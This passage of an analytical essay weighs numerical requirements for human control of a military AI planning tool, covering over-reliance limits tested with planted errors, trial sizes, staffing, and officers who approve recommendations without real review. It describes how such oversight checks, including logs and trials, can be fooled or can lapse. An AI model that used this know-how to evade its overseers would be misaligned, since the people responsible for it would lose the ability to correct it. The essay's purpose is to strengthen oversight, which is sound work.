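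A program could derive a limit from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose the tool makes 120 recommendations over the brigade's ten busy hours each day, and 5% of them, or six, are unsound. If officers accept 10% of the unsound ones, they will adopt about four unsound plans a week. That is far too many for plans that put fire near a village, but it may be tolerable for moving supplies, especially if a staff without the tool does worse. The Air Force trial suggests that it might, since fewer than half of people's own plans in that trial were viable.

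A limit of 1% would cut that to about one unsound plan every 17 days. But to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 planted errors with none accepted, compared with 29 for the 10% limit. At one error per officer, the trial would need 299 officers for more than three hours each. Simpkiss warns writers against setting standards higher than necessary or values that no one can achieve. When the stakes call for a limit that no affordable trial can verify, the program would do better not to use the tool for those plans.

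### Whether fixed numbers tie commanders' hands

The US government defended the word "appropriate" in 2018 by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies. Boardman and McNeish agree that control has to change with the environment, the command structure and the AI itself. They expect reassessing control quickly during an operation to be challenging, but consider it necessary. On this view, a six-minute check that suits open country could be wrong for a city a week later.

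Requirements writers reply that a number should come with its conditions and rationale. A commander who knows that the six-minute figure was based on three important facts per plan can see why a plan for a city, with perhaps ten such facts, needs longer. The numbers also bind the contractor, not the commander, who can still run the tool with one officer in an emergency, knowing that some recommendations will go unchecked.

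The queue in the time requirement could get in the way, however, because it holds back recommendations. McDermott and colleagues set a general requirement that automation must not stop operators from exceeding normal limits when they judge it necessary. The brigade tool should therefore let the commander release the queue, and should keep marking any recommendations that nobody has checked. This addition would answer most of the complaint about commanders.

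The complaint that numbers go out of date quickly is harder to answer, because retesting can account for a new model behind the same screen but not for a new way of working. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, observe that more capable and interactive AI challenges the older picture of a machine doing a well-defined task while a person supervises. An officer might spend 20 minutes building a plan in conversation with the tool, accepting some suggestions and changing others. The officer would then have no single recommendation to adopt or reject, so the over-reliance rate would have no clear meaning. Testers could plant false facts in the conversation and count how many reach the final plan, but the office would have to rewrite the requirement to allow that.

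### Staffing and training

HFM-330 and van Diggelen locate control in people and organizations as well as equipment. The AutoPractices toolkit, a set of practices for strengthening human agency over AI, reflects the same view in its separate stages for procurement, for testing, for training and human-system integration, and for command. If this view is right, a specification for one tool addresses only a small part of the problem.

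HSI specialists can fairly answer that their field has always included manpower and training. The time budget, for example, results in a demand for four officers. But in the capability documents that Simpkiss describes, a demand like this goes into a section for HSI matters not covered elsewhere, which has no thresholds and where mentioning the concern is usually enough. Now that JCIDS is ending, a service that writes its own format could require a number for staffing as well.

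Even then, the contractor can't make the brigade keep its officers. The tool might pass its trial with two trained officers, but a year later the brigade might have only one, who has just arrived from another job. The contractor would still have met every requirement, but the trial result would no longer describe what happens at headquarters. Couch and Miller list seven threats to human autonomy in teams with AI, including inadequate time, poor trust calibration and lack of expertise. The five requirements partly address time pressure and poor calibration, but their only provision for expertise is the word "trained".

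Boardman and McNeish also warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the systems together. For example, an artillery tool might take the brigade's adopted plan as its input, and the artillery officer might assume that the brigade had checked every location in it, when the brigade's officer had opened the sources for only three facts. Both tools could have passed their own trials. Someone would have to test the two headquarters together to find this gap, and neither contractor's specification would require that test.

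This objection survives, then, though it is an argument for adding requirements on the armed forces and not for dropping those on contractors.

### Approval without thought

Participants in the UN talks worry about human control that exists only in name, and a numerical limit could hide it. An officer might approve everything while the program cites a certificate showing that its officers catch 90% of errors.

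The planted errors only partly solve this problem. An officer who approves everything will fail the trial, but officers know they are being tested. They may check carefully during a three-hour trial, then stop checking after six weeks of mostly sound recommendations in regular use. If the tool is right 95% of the time, an officer who approves everything will be right just as often, and a supervisor will see nothing unusual.

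Logs would identify some of these officers. A person who approved a plan four seconds after it appeared can't have opened the sources for three facts. But logged times and clicks can't prove that an officer used judgment, because an officer might leave the plan on the screen for six minutes while talking on the radio, or open every source without reading it. A unit could learn more by planting errors in plans during exercises every few months, when nobody would act on the plans.

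Van Diggelen argues that part of the problem is the job itself, because a person asked to act as a failsafe has a "dull and time-consuming task". He suggests designs in which the machine handles tasks without moral content and a person takes over when a moral decision arises. Suppose only four of the 12 recommendations in an hour involve force or danger to civilians, and the other eight need a one-minute look. Total review time would fall from 72 minutes to 32, or 53% of one officer's time, and the officer would have fewer and more interesting decisions to make.

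A person or the tool still has to sort the recommendations. In van Diggelen's example, the person notices that a situation has become a moral one, which requires the attention that the design was meant to save. He also mentions machines that only recognize morally sensitive situations and leave the decision to people. If the brigade tool did the sorting and missed a case, a plan that endangered a village would get one minute of review. The program could test for that by planting dangerous plans among the routine ones, so this design adds a test without removing any. Such tests weaken the objection, though none will cover ordinary operations.

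### A duty that belongs to people

A specification for equipment can include human judgment even though the law of war places its duties on people, and a commander answers for an order whatever software helped to draft it. Van Diggelen accepts that these duties fall on people. An inspector can find a banned chemical in a weapon, he argues, but human control "is not a property of technology alone" and depends on the relation between people, technology and context.

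He does not accept the conclusion and proposes making control a core objective of analysis, design and evaluation. He compares control to safety, which nobody can observe directly in a factory either. Over the years, safety research has still led to technical standards, training programs and safety officers. The brigade tool's requirements, like Boardman and McNeish's examples, are meant to ensure only that an officer who wants to use judgment will have the sources, alternatives and time to do so.

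These tests can't assess a choice that has no predetermined right answer. Suppose the tool offers a fast route that endangers a village and a slower one that exposes the brigade's own soldiers to artillery. Both are feasible, rest on true facts, and stay within the commander's limits. Both are therefore sound by the specification's definition, and the planted-error trial has no error to count. Reviewers could ask several experienced commanders what they would do, but disagreement among them would not show that the duty officer had judged badly.

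How much this matters depends on which text the program has to satisfy. The program could make a good case that a tool meeting the five requirements allows appropriate judgment, as Directive 3000.09 requires, but the Senate's 2026 bill would have the department ensure that officers use that judgment. In a choice like the one between the two routes, the department could show that the officer saw both options and had six minutes, but it would need the commander, not the contractor, to provide evidence that the officer used judgment.
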